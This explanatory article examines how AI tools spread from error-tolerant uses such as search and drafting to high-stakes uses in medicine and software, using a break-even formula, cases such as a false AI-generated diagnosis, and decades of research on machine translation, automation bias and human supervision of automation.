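# How AI spreads from uses that tolerate errors to uses that do not, and whether checking habits keep up

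## What makes a use of AI tolerant of errors

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools make mistakes, and how much harm these do depends on how people use the output. Organisations have tended to adopt AI first for work such as searching, indexing and drafting, where a wrong answer does little harm or someone soon notices it. They later extended it to medicine, law and the running of live computer systems, where a wrong answer can injure someone or do irreversible damage. The history runs from the machine translation of the 1950s to the medical note-takers and coding agents of 2026. Researchers in psychology, medicine and computer science have asked whether people check the output more carefully when more depends on it.

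A doctor's surgery might use an AI tool to summarise hospital letters. A clerk who wants last year's cardiology letter can skim the summaries to find it. If a summary is wrong, the clerk opens the wrong letter, notices the mistake and tries another. But if the surgery files the same summary in the patient's record as the list of diagnoses and medicines, perhaps nobody will open the letter again, and the next doctor may prescribe from the list.

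*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a filed summary of this kind that went wrong in London. A healthy man in his mid-twenties was invited to diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. He had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but an entry in his record from around that time, produced by an AI tool called Annie, listed Type 2 diabetes, likely angina and a set of drugs with doses. It also gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". According to a health service representative, the member of staff who reviewed the summary spotted the mistake but got distracted and saved the uncorrected version. If staff had used the summary only to help them find a letter, the same errors would have wasted a minute.

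### How many errors a use can bear

A little arithmetic makes the difference exact. Let b be the benefit of using the tool once, c the cost of checking its output, p the tool's error rate and L the loss from an uncaught error. Let d be the catch rate, the share of the tool's errors that someone or something stops before they do harm. An error then gets through with probability p(1 − d), and the average value of one use is

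b − c − p(1 − d)L

The tool is worth having as long as this is above zero. Setting it equal to zero and solving for p gives the highest tolerable error rate:

(b − c) / ((1 − d)L)

A use of AI is error-tolerant if the tool is worth using at its actual error rate, because its errors do little harm, are easily caught or can be reversed. It is error-intolerant if the harm from a few uncaught errors outweighs the tool's benefits.

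Suppose, using invented figures, that filing an AI summary saves $10 of staff time, checking it costs $2, and an uncaught error costs $20,000. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors lets one in ten through, so each error the tool makes costs $2,000 on average. With $8 left after checking, the tool breaks even if 0.4% of its summaries are wrong, or one in 250. If the reviewer catches only 50% of errors, the break-even rate falls to 0.08%, or one in 1,250. The tolerable error rate is then a fifth of what it was, although the software is the same. For the clerk hunting for a letter, a summary might save $1, need no check and cost $2 in wasted time when wrong, so the tool would break even if it were wrong half the time.

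A poor check can be worse than none. With no check, the highest tolerable error rate is b/L, which is 0.05% in the example. A check raises that rate only if d is greater than c/b, that is, if the share of errors it catches exceeds the share of the benefit it uses up. A $2 check on a $10 benefit has to catch more than 20% of errors. Checking clinical text can use up far more of the benefit. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites simulations in which clinicians needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit each AI draft. At an assumed $120 an hour, that check costs $9, so for the same $10 benefit it would have to catch more than 90% of errors.

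Many users know roughly how serious a mistake would be but not what error rate to require. They can instead work out how serious an error would have to be to cancel out the tool's benefit, which Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls the break-even defect cost. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each of those errors takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

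### Why tolerance does not belong to the model

None of the five quantities depends on the AI model alone. Even the error rate depends on what someone decides to count as an error, and that changes with the use. *One note in three* (2026) audited three ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Changing only the review standard raised the share of notes with a flagged error from 28% to 97%. *FACTWASH* (2026), which tests a filter for AI rewrites, gives the example of the words "according to the AP", which a news summary can properly leave out, while a stored memory that drops them records a reported claim as fact. Whether an omission matters also depends on the use. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, a breast surgery team scored AI summaries of 62 patient charts, and 84% earned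 high marks for accuracy but 45% earned poor marks for leaving out pertinent information. Those omissions would be tolerable for a clerk looking for a document but not for a surgeon relying on the summary.

The catch rate varies even more. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) followed 217 notes that doctors at two American health care organisations dictated in 2016. The speech recognition software left 468 clinically significant errors, meaning they could change how a reader understood the note and so affect the patient's care. After professional transcriptionists edited the notes, 41 remained, and after the doctors reviewed and signed them, 21 remained. The transcriptionists removed about 91% of the serious errors and the doctors about half of the rest (net figures, since an editor can also introduce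 mistakes). That is close to the gap between 0.9 and 0.5 in the worked example, although the doctors had the harder job because the transcriptionists had already removed the easy errors.

Other reviewers do worse. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 draft replies to patients, four of them with planted errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which the company inserted one clearly dangerous command into the permission requests shown to 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent, a program that writes and runs code. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest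 in the result because it sells the product. The testers were also not working on their own code, and people with more to lose might do better. Still, if benefit, cost and loss were equal, a tool checked automatically could make nearly eight times as many errors as one checked by the testers.

Catching an error also takes two steps, detecting it and correcting it, and either can fail. The London reviewer completed the first step but failed at the second. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error review in the American food assistance programme, assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it is able to detect and that human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so only 64% of the detectable errors are corrected.

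One reason people miss errors they could have caught is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Experiments on supervised automation had documented it well before the chatbots of the 2020s. It produces omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a machine's wrong advice despite available evidence against it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports both kinds of error among 120 medical students who used a simulated prescribing system with a reliable drug reference a click away. When the software failed to flag a dangerous prescription, the students missed the danger in 78% of cases, against 49% when they had no software. When it raised a false alarm about a safe drug, they withheld the drug in 64% of cases.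 A related term, complacency, means monitoring a machine less closely than its error rate and the stakes call for. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, and requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

Whether a use of AI tolerates honest mistakes depends on the tool, the checker and the consequences together. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that safety engineers have traditionally assessed a system in its context of use, so that a self-driving car is safe or unsafe on particular roads, at particular speeds and in particular weather. *AI safety is not a model property* makes a similar case about deliberate misuse, comparing a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

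A more accurate model may not reduce the errors that get through. Lijo treats checking as a search with diminishing returns, in which a sensible worker stops once another minute of checking is likely to save less than a minute. If an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with if missed, checking saves time only when more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. As long as the tool's error rate is above that level, workers let errors through at the same 0.85% rate, because they spend less time checking a more accurate tool's drafts.

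### What the formula leaves out

An average doesn't show whether errors come singly or all at once. The formula gives the same result for 100,000 summaries whether their forty uncaught errors are unrelated slips or one misread drug name repeated forty times. But software repeats the same error wherever it is used. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) cites a failure in England's breast screening system that affected 122,000 women, and coding errors in QRisk2, a heart disease risk calculator, that affected 270,000 people. A surgery might see years of savings and then one loss larger than all of them. However, a single repair can fix a repeated fault everywhere, provided that somebody finds it.

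An error may go undetected for a long time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats that whole period as part of the cost of verification. Delay raises L, since a wrong diagnosis can shape several years of treatment. It also distorts the other estimates, because a manager who has seen the savings but not yet the losses will underestimate the error rate. Waiting for complaints is therefore a poor way to measure p. Lijo calculates that showing with 95% confidence that a tool errs in fewer than 0.85% of drafts requires checking 352 drafts and finding no errors. By the same rule, showing that the rate is below the worked example's 0.08% would require about 3,700 error-free drafts.

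The formula has a single loss, L, but the person deciding how carefully to check often bears only part of it. If a doctor bore $1,000 of the $20,000 loss, the tool would look worth using to that doctor at error rates up to 8%, twenty times the true limit. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker and an employer with different losses and shows that handing a task to AI can benefit the worker while harming the employer. The worker in the model is fully rational and has no automation bias, so weak checking is not by itself evidence of a psychological failing. Patients have even less say than employers. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports a warning from the watchdog Healthwatch England that patients are often the ones who notice the errors.

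### How checking carries over from one use to another

Carry-over occurs when trust, checking habits, procedures or settings from one use of AI persist in another with different stakes or a different error rate. In the formula, the stakes (L) or the error rate (p) go up while the checking stays the same. Carry-over can happen through a person's checking habits, an organisation's staffing and procedures, a product's default settings, or an output reused for a purpose nobody checked it for.

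A person's habits with a tool start with a belief about how good it is. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found that people who had come to rate an AI ten points higher on one task began the next task rating it three to four points higher, although its accuracy differed between tasks. In Lijo's model, a worker who believes a fairly error-prone tool is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, because someone has to deal with the extra errors. Lijo tested the idea on AI reviewers, not people. Reviewers given the true error rate let no wrong figures through, while those told it was ten times lower let one through in 22.5% of briefs.

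Organisations carry their old division of labour into new uses of AI. In the hospitals that Zhou and colleagues studied, doctors took a last look at notes and signed them after a professional transcriptionist had corrected them. Where doctors dictate straight into the record, there is no transcriptionist and the doctor's review becomes the only check. If doctors still removed about half of the serious errors, some 240 of the 468 would remain in the notes instead of 21. They would probably catch more in raw text, where many mistakes are glaring, but they would need more time than the old procedure allowed. A tool's registration can also fail to keep up with how the tool is used. Nolan reports that Annie was registered in Britain as a Class I medical device, the low-risk category that includes bandages, but a tool whose output informs decisions about care may belong in a stricter category.

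A default setting can carry over from one use to another without anyone forming a habit or writing a procedure. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at first asked for permission before each command, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that followed. In August 2026 Anthropic made its automated check the default on most subscription plans, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. The published tests, which cover only Claude Code, suggest that the new default is safer than a tired user clicking "approve", so a setting that carries over can also improve safety. They don't show how many errors the check catches outside coding, and even for coding Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

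An output can also move by itself, as the false diabetes diagnosis did. It began as a suggested summary for staff to correct, became an entry in a medical record, and then presumably prompted the invitation to eye screening. Whoever sent the invitation had no reason to suspect that the diagnosis was a draft. A nurse caught the error during an unrelated blood test by asking the patient about the diagnosis.

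Carry-over need not be harmful. People who practise where errors matter little may learn where a tool fails and apply that knowledge elsewhere, which would raise d, or lower c because they know where to look. There is some evidence for this. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students using a general-purpose AI agent trusted it less when it drafted emails than when it gave advice, and had a much stronger wish to approve its actions when it drafted emails, apparently because nobody can take back a sent email. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong, though The Decoder, covering the same data, found the increase in interruptions slight. Biswas and colleagues found that people learn from a tool's mistakes within a task, but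 at about half the ideal rate.

Wanting to approve an email doesn't mean a person will spot the mistake in it. People can learn from practice only what they get to see, and while a clerk who opens the wrong letter finds out at once, a doctor who signs a wrong dose may never hear of it. A tool's failures can also differ between uses. If it finds the right letter nearly every time, months of searching with it would teach a clerk very little about how often it invents a dose.

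## Machine translation and reading machines find forgiving uses, 1954 to 1995

Machine translation was one of the first jobs researchers gave computers besides arithmetic, and they first aimed at a use that tolerates few errors. On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University invited reporters in New York to watch a machine translate Russian sentences into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in the sentences, and a printer produced the English almost at once. Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, reported in the *New York Times* that the scholars involved expected quick and accurate translation within a few years, particularly in technical subjects. Leon Dostert, who led Georgetown's side, thought three to five years might be enough for important fields in several languages.

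The demonstration was much narrower than the forecasts. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reports that the system had 250 vocabulary items and six rules, and that it translated just over 60 sentences, most of them about organic chemistry. Each Russian item had at most two English equivalents. None of the sentences contained a negative or was a question, and the dictionary entries for the showier sentences, on subjects such as law and politics, existed only for the demonstration. Dostert wanted to attract research money, and in 1956 he got it from the CIA.

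The funders were disappointed by the results and set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee to investigate. ALPAC (1966) judged the field by its original goal of producing English indistinguishable from an American scientist's own. It found that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help, and that none was about to. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. At the US Air Force's translation centre, machine translation followed by editing took an average of 109 days per document. Outside contractors usually took 65 days plus 1.3 days per thousand words, so they were faster for documents under about 34,000 words.

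ALPAC printed recent machine output beside the 1954 sentences and observed that the older ones were easier to read. Hutchins calls the comparison invalid, because Georgetown had built the 1954 system around its sample sentences, while the later systems had to translate whole scientific articles. The comparison was still damaging. Nelson (1967), reporting on ALPAC's findings for *Science*, counted only a few American institutions that still had machine translation projects.

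### Readers accepted what translators would not

Two computational linguists later argued that the field had suffered from badly chosen uses as well as from bad output. Church and Hovy (1993), in *Good Applications for Crummy Machine Translation*, a paper they had written in 1991, proposed that researchers should pick the use first and judge the system by how well it served that use. A good application, they wrote, should have as many as possible of six marks:

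- it sets reasonable expectations;
- it makes economic sense;
- it attracts the people meant to use it;
- it draws on the machine's strengths and doesn't compete with the human's;
- its users can tell what the system can and cannot do;
- it moves the field towards a sensible long-term goal.

The obvious application did badly on most of these. In full post-editing, a professional translator corrects a machine's draft until it reads like human work. Taum-Aviation, a system for translating aircraft maintenance manuals from English into French, depended on revision of this kind. A research group at the University of Montreal had developed it for the Canadian government, and in 1980 an independent consultant compared its costs with those of human translators. Isabelle and Bourbeau (1985), in *TAUM-AVIATION*, give the results in Canadian dollars per word:

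| Step | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation and input | 0.014 | none |
| Translation | 0.079 | 0.100 |
| Human revision | 0.068 | 0.030 |
| Transcription and proofreading | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| Total | 0.183 | 0.145 |

The machine saved 2.1 cents a word on translation, but its drafts cost 3.8 cents more to revise, and the whole process cost 26% more. In the value formula, the extra checking cost more than the tool saved, even before counting the errors that revisers missed. The machine did halve the human time involved, and Isabelle and Bourbeau thought that better word processing and fewer untranslated sentences could lower the direct costs. But the system would have needed at least six million words of work a year to break even, which meant expensive new dictionaries for other subjects, and the government stopped the funding.

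Other evaluations also found post-editing slower or more expensive than human translation. Church and Hovy cite an estimate from 1979 that full post-editing cost 475 Belgian francs per hundred words, compared with 150 to 250 for human translation. In a Canadian government trial of a commercial system called Weidner, human translators working alone were nearly twice as fast as the machine and its editors together. Even when the evaluators excluded the machine's running time, text entry and one round of dictionary updates, the machine and its editors were 5% slower. Some commercial customers reported gains, in one case a 75% rise in output, and Church and Hovy accepted that post-editing was probably worthwhile in some places.

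Translators also hated the work. One text in the Canadian trial contained a long list of crop varieties, and Weidner put a French article in front of nearly every name. French usually requires the article but drops it in tables, so the post-editor had to delete each one and fix the capital letter after it. When the trial ended, none of the participants wanted to keep using Weidner for the same texts.

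Readers who wanted speed were much happier. From 1963 to 1973, Euratom's research centre at Ispra in Italy and the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee used the Georgetown system to translate scientific papers and gave staff the unedited output. ALPAC had printed a sample from Ispra, which rendered guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", as evidence that machine translation was still poor. Yet in a 1972–73 survey that Church and Hovy describe, 96% of users had recommended the service to colleagues or said they would. They judged 21% of the text unintelligible and needed almost twice as long to read it as an English original. Even so, 87% preferred it to human translation if the human version took three times as long to arrive. Some added that they didn't mind throwing a translation away when the paper was of little interest, because nobody had laboured over the translation.

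These figures record what readers thought of the translations, not how often they were misled. ALPAC had some evidence on that. In a 1965 test of the Air Force's system, people who read raw machine output were less accurate than people who read human translations, by 10% in physics and 16% in the earth sciences. Some of the errors must have passed unnoticed. Unlike a garbled sentence, a smooth sentence with the wrong meaning gives readers no reason to be careful, which mattered more once hospitals took up machine translation. At Ispra, such an error would probably have meant an hour spent on the wrong paper, and a scientist who meant to rely on a result could still order a proper translation.

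Translators at the European Commission offered a "rapid post-editing" service, in which they lightly edited machine output at four or five pages an hour for colleagues who preferred speed to polish. Thirteen of the 35 translators volunteered, knowing they could stop if they disliked it. Readers could also go back to ordinary translation whenever they wanted, and Church and Hovy attributed the service's success to both groups having a choice.

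### Small tools first

ALPAC had already seen computers help translators in a more limited way. At the German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim, a computer printed a list of the technical terms in a text, in order, with their German equivalents. Translators without the list took 66% longer on average, and those with it made a third fewer errors. The computer looked up the terms, which it did well, and the translator still read and wrote every sentence.

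*The Proper Place of Men and Machines in Language Translation* (Kay, 1980) turned this approach into a programme. Martin Kay, a computational linguist at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, wanted machines to take over the functions of translation one at a time, starting with those that had little to do with language. Translators would first get a good text editor, then a dictionary they could open by pointing at a word, and then a memory for technical terms, so that changing one instance of a term changed all the linked ones. The machine would offer to translate a selected passage only later. At each stage it would do "only what we know we can do reliably".

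Kay's plan built in checking by letting the translator tell the machine to stop and ask whenever it met a certain kind of decision, such as what a pronoun referred to. Kay thought this much better than correcting a finished draft, because one wrong decision early in a sentence leads to others. But the translator also decided how often the machine should ask, and could tell it not to ask at all. Kay foresaw errors when a translator "consigns too much to the machine" but offered no test for how much was too much. The safeguard therefore depended on translators' judgment of how far to trust the machine, and a long run of good results might lead them to ask for fewer questions.

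Church and Hovy took up Kay's idea and openly aimed to use modest tools to "sneak technology into" people's work. Among other things, they proposed a "Cliff-note" mode for email, named after the American study guides. It would print an English equivalent under the harder words of a French message and leave the reader to work out the rest. At first the mode would only look words up in a table, but over time it would become more like machine translation. The Canadian government's 900 staff translators were due to start in a similar way, with a workstation made of ordinary word-processing and dictionary software. Church and Hovy wrote that once the workstation had a record of success, its designers would be much better placed to introduce tools that were more exciting but also riskier for the managers.

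They said almost nothing about who would check the riskier tools. None of the six marks mentions checking. The fifth, that users should know what the system can and cannot do, comes closest, and Cliff-note mode met it because looking up words is so simple. In their example it glossed *nom* (name) as "behalf", because the system had learned its vocabulary from parliamentary debates, in which speakers often say *au nom de*, "on behalf of". A reader who had the French in view could see that "behalf" made no sense and guess again. With full translation, readers would have less reason to look at the French, and those with the weakest French, who needed the tool most, would be the least able to catch its mistakes. The plan relied on carry-over, using the trust people had built up with the simple tool to win acceptance for the advanced one, but it included no step for measuring the new error rate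 or changing the checking to match.

The modest tools did sell. *Commercial Applications of Natural Language Processing* (Church and Rau, 1995) describes a word-processing industry worth billions of dollars, in which spelling checkers had become standard. A spelling checker marks a doubtful word and proposes alternatives, and the writer, who knows what the word should be, quickly accepts or ignores them. Church and Rau also thought that translation memories, which store old translations and reuse them when the same sentence recurs, might matter more commercially than machine translation. Translation memories need more care than spelling checkers, because an error in a stored translation comes back every time someone reuses it.

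### Passing doubtful cases to a person

Kay's further objection to machine translation as others practised it applies to any tool that people have to check. Suppose a program translates 90% of pronouns correctly but doesn't show which ones it got wrong. A reviser who needs a reliable text has to examine every pronoun, and finding and checking each one takes more effort than correcting the few mistakes. Kay argued that the program might as well be right 50% of the time, since the reviser's work would be much the same. Errors also add up, so a machine that gets each decision right 90% of the time gets a passage with seven decisions entirely right only 48% of the time. A program that marked its doubtful cases would save work, because the reviser could check only those.

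People who designed machines to read print and handwriting already had a rule for deciding when to pass an item to a person. C. K. Chow, a researcher at IBM, published it in 1970 in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. The machine estimates how probable each possible reading of a character is and accepts the likeliest only if its probability is high enough. Otherwise it passes the item to a person, which is known as the reject option. Chow proved that if the probabilities are right, no other rule leaves fewer errors for the same number of items passed on. The rule suited cheque reading and post sorting because there were a great many items, a clerk could type in an unclear amount or address in seconds, and a bank or post office could roughly estimate what a mistake would cost.

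The threshold for sending a cheque to a clerk depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a misread cheque costs a bank $5 and that a clerk can key in the amount for 5 cents. Accepting a machine reading with a 1% chance of error also costs 5 cents on average, so the bank should send clerks any cheque with a higher chance of error. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 cheques are clear, with a 0.2% chance of error each, and 100 are scrawled, with a 5% chance. Having clerks key all of them would cost $50, and accepting all the machine's readings would cost an average of $34 in errors. Sending clerks only the scrawled ones would cost $5 in keying and an average of $9 in errors, or $14 in total.

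The same threshold can be badly wrong for another use. If the bank moves the machine to payments on which a misreading costs $50, the break-even chance of error drops to 0.1% and clerks should key every item, at a total cost of $50. If nobody changes the threshold, the machine still accepts the 900 clear items and the total is $95. The right threshold also depends on how accurate the clerks are. If they mistype 0.5% of amounts, passing a cheque to them costs 7.5 cents once their errors are counted, and the right threshold for the original cheques is 1.5%.

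Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. If the machine gave the scrawled cheques a 0.5% chance of error when the true figure was 5%, it would accept them all, and the bank would again pay $34, however carefully the bank had chosen its threshold. A bank can discover this error only by having someone check a sample of the cheques the machine accepted.

Taum-Meteo, an earlier system from the Montreal group, passed doubtful cases to translators without estimating any probabilities. It had been translating Canadian weather forecasts from English into French since May 1977. *The METEO System* (Thouin, 1982) explains that Taum-Meteo rejected a whole sentence, rather than translating part of it, whenever it met a word missing from its dictionary or a construction that was ambiguous or not covered by its grammar. A translator saw the sentence on screen and supplied the French, and the finished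 forecast went out over the telecommunications network. The system handled about 80% of the words it received without human help, which came to half of the weather section's total output. Translators also stayed longer once they no longer had to translate every forecast by hand. Few had previously stayed in the section more than six months, but by the time Thouin wrote, all but one had been there for at least two or three years.

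Sailors and farmers relied on these forecasts, so errors in them could do harm. The use worked because forecasters wrote in a small, repetitive language in which Meteo seldom mistranslated a sentence without rejecting it. Isabelle and Bourbeau called Meteo the only system of its time to produce high-quality translation that needed no human revision. As Church and Hovy point out, the 80% measures how much Meteo translated unaided, not how much it translated correctly. During the first three years, translators had gone through printouts of its work looking for weaknesses. In regular operation they saw only the sentences it rejected, so a mistake in an accepted sentence went straight to the public. Thouin thought it unwise to give up human control in this way, and wanted translators to be able to reread and correct the accepted sentences as well.

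Taum-Aviation, too, left out sentences it couldn't analyse, between 20% and 40% of the total in 1981, but people still had to revise the rest. Its developers also tested moving it from hydraulics manuals to electronics manuals. The dictionary restricted which words could go together. For instance, "plug" could not be the object of the verb "drain", so in "Remove dust cap and drain plug" the system read "drain plug" as the name of a part. The restrictions written for hydraulics did more harm than good in electronics, but the system's analysis of English grammar worked slightly better on the new manuals than on the old ones, after a few corrections.

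## What experiments showed about people who supervise automation, 1983 to 2010

Once Taum-Meteo was in regular use, nobody had to read the sentences it accepted. Power stations, chemical plants and airlines, however, had to keep people on duty to watch their automatic controls and take over if something went wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that people do this job badly. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators with the rest, including watching the machine.

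Even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken, and an operator who has seen the system run well for a long time won't be looking for that. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

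Taking over is even harder. Manual skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again, and usually has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely. Operators who ran a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but a supervisor who has to act at once has no time for that. Bainbridge worried that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

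Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them practice on simulators. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, since they get the least practice at work. Bainbridge advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

### Steady machines and missed failures

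Bainbridge offered little evidence on how often supervisors miss a machine's failures. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, describes an early attempt to measure this. People handled simulated air traffic for two hours with an aid that failed twice. They reacted more slowly to the first failure than to the second, so there was no sign that complacency grew with time.

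Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, suspected that those people had coped because they had only one thing to do. They tested 40 people in two experiments on a simple flight simulator. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the set-up of what appears to be the main experiment, which had 24 adults. Each person had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, keep two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps on and off, and supervise an automatic system that monitored four gauges.

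A gauge's pointer shifted away from the middle 16 times in each ten-minute block. Usually the automatic system detected the fault, lit a red warning light and fixed the fault within four seconds. When it failed to detect one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to spot the fault and press a key. For half the participants, the system caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or nine (56.25%). For the others, it switched between those two levels every block.

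Both groups had been good at spotting faults when they did the whole job by hand, and in the first ten minutes with the automation they did not differ significantly. In every later block the people with the steady system did worse. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, the standard review of this research, give average detection rates of 82% with variable reliability and 33% with constant reliability. Applying those averages to the number of faults the system missed gives a rough count of how many nobody caught:

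| System | Faults it missed, of 16 | Share people detected | Faults nobody caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 87.5% | 2 | 33% | 1.3 |
| Constant, 56.25% | 7 | 33% | 4.7 |
| Variable | 4.5 on average | 82% | 0.8 |

The variable system missed more than twice as many faults as the better of the two steady systems, but fewer faults were missed by both the machine and the person.

The researchers had predicted the effect from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", which holds that people form an impression of something when they first meet it and don't reconsider if it behaves the same way each time. A system that misses the same number of faults in every block, even a high number, gives its supervisor no reason to reconsider. This would explain why the people with the 56.25% system did no better than those with the 87.5% system, although they had far more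 evidence that their system was unreliable. But with 24 people split into four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between those two groups.

When supervising the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was steady. Competition for attention therefore seems to have caused much of the poor monitoring in the flight simulator. But a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), found that people over-relied on automation even in single tasks, such as interpreting heart tracings. Having the gauges out of view doesn't fully explain the problem either. Prinzel reports a later experiment that put the automated task in the centre of the screen, and people still monitored it poorly when its reliability was constant.

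### Following wrong advice

The 1993 experiment compared one kind of automation with another, while Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had a computer aid with people who had none. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, steering with a joystick, watching gauges and pressing a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters warned these students that the aid was sometimes wrong, but said the gauges and the map were always accurate.

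Aviation Today (2000) reports the results of an experiment in which some students had an automated aid and others did not. Of the 100 events in the experiment, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the correct information was on the screen. Only one of these students followed none of the wrong instructions.

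In Skitka's report, students who had the aid did better over all 100 events than students who didn't, averaging 88.7 correct responses against 83.7. The aid gained them about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it got right and lost them about six on the 12 it got wrong. The paper's abstract leads with the finding that people without the aid outperformed those with it, a result that applies to the 12 events the aid got wrong. The aid was worth having if all mistakes were equally serious, but not if a mistake on one of those 12 events was more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake elsewhere.

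The participants underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94%. People can evidently follow a machine's instructions even when they have a fairly low opinion of it. Participants who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

### Whether expertise protects

Kathleen Mosier and colleagues ran similar tests on professional pilots, because students have no experience of real cockpits and don't risk losing a licence. In a 1992 experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an electronic checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine during a simulated engine fire. Of the pilots using it, 75% shut down that engine, compared with 25% of those using a paper checklist.

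In a later study, pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that the cockpit had five other indicators of a fire, but almost all the pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards they wrote in a questionnaire that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. More experienced pilots were also more likely to make omission errors.

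These studies show that experts make errors too, but not that pilots are as prone to error as students, because the two groups did different tasks. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) summarises an experiment by Victor Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automatic aid the whole time it was failing.

This kind of reliance can be fatal outside a simulator. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed just after take-off from Detroit, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two people on the ground. The crew had not extended the wing flaps and slats, and the system that should have warned them was not working. Investigators blamed the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist. Prinzel attributes the accident partly to complacent reliance on the automation, but lapses in monitoring also have other causes. Gawron cites a study of incident reports from 1986 to 1992 in which distraction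 by another task was the most common reason for failing to monitor.

### What training and accountability can do

Skitka tested ways to keep people from following an automated aid's wrong instructions and from missing events it failed to announce. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Working in pairs made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or telling students during training that they must verify the instructions. Students who were taught about both kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. This teaching had no effect on how many unannounced events they missed, where no instruction prompted them to check.

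Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that practice alone does not cure complacency, and that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent automation bias. Letting people experience the machine's failures during training works better than describing them, because people who have experienced failures look at the underlying information more often. Holding people accountable had mixed results. Students made fewer errors when experimenters told them they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Telling pilots they were accountable had no clear effect, but pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

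The review attributes both complacency and automation bias to people shifting their attention from the raw information to their other tasks. Some people don't look at the gauge, and others look without taking in what it shows, so recording whether someone opened the right screen is a poor test of whether they checked. The review also found more bias when a machine recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis.

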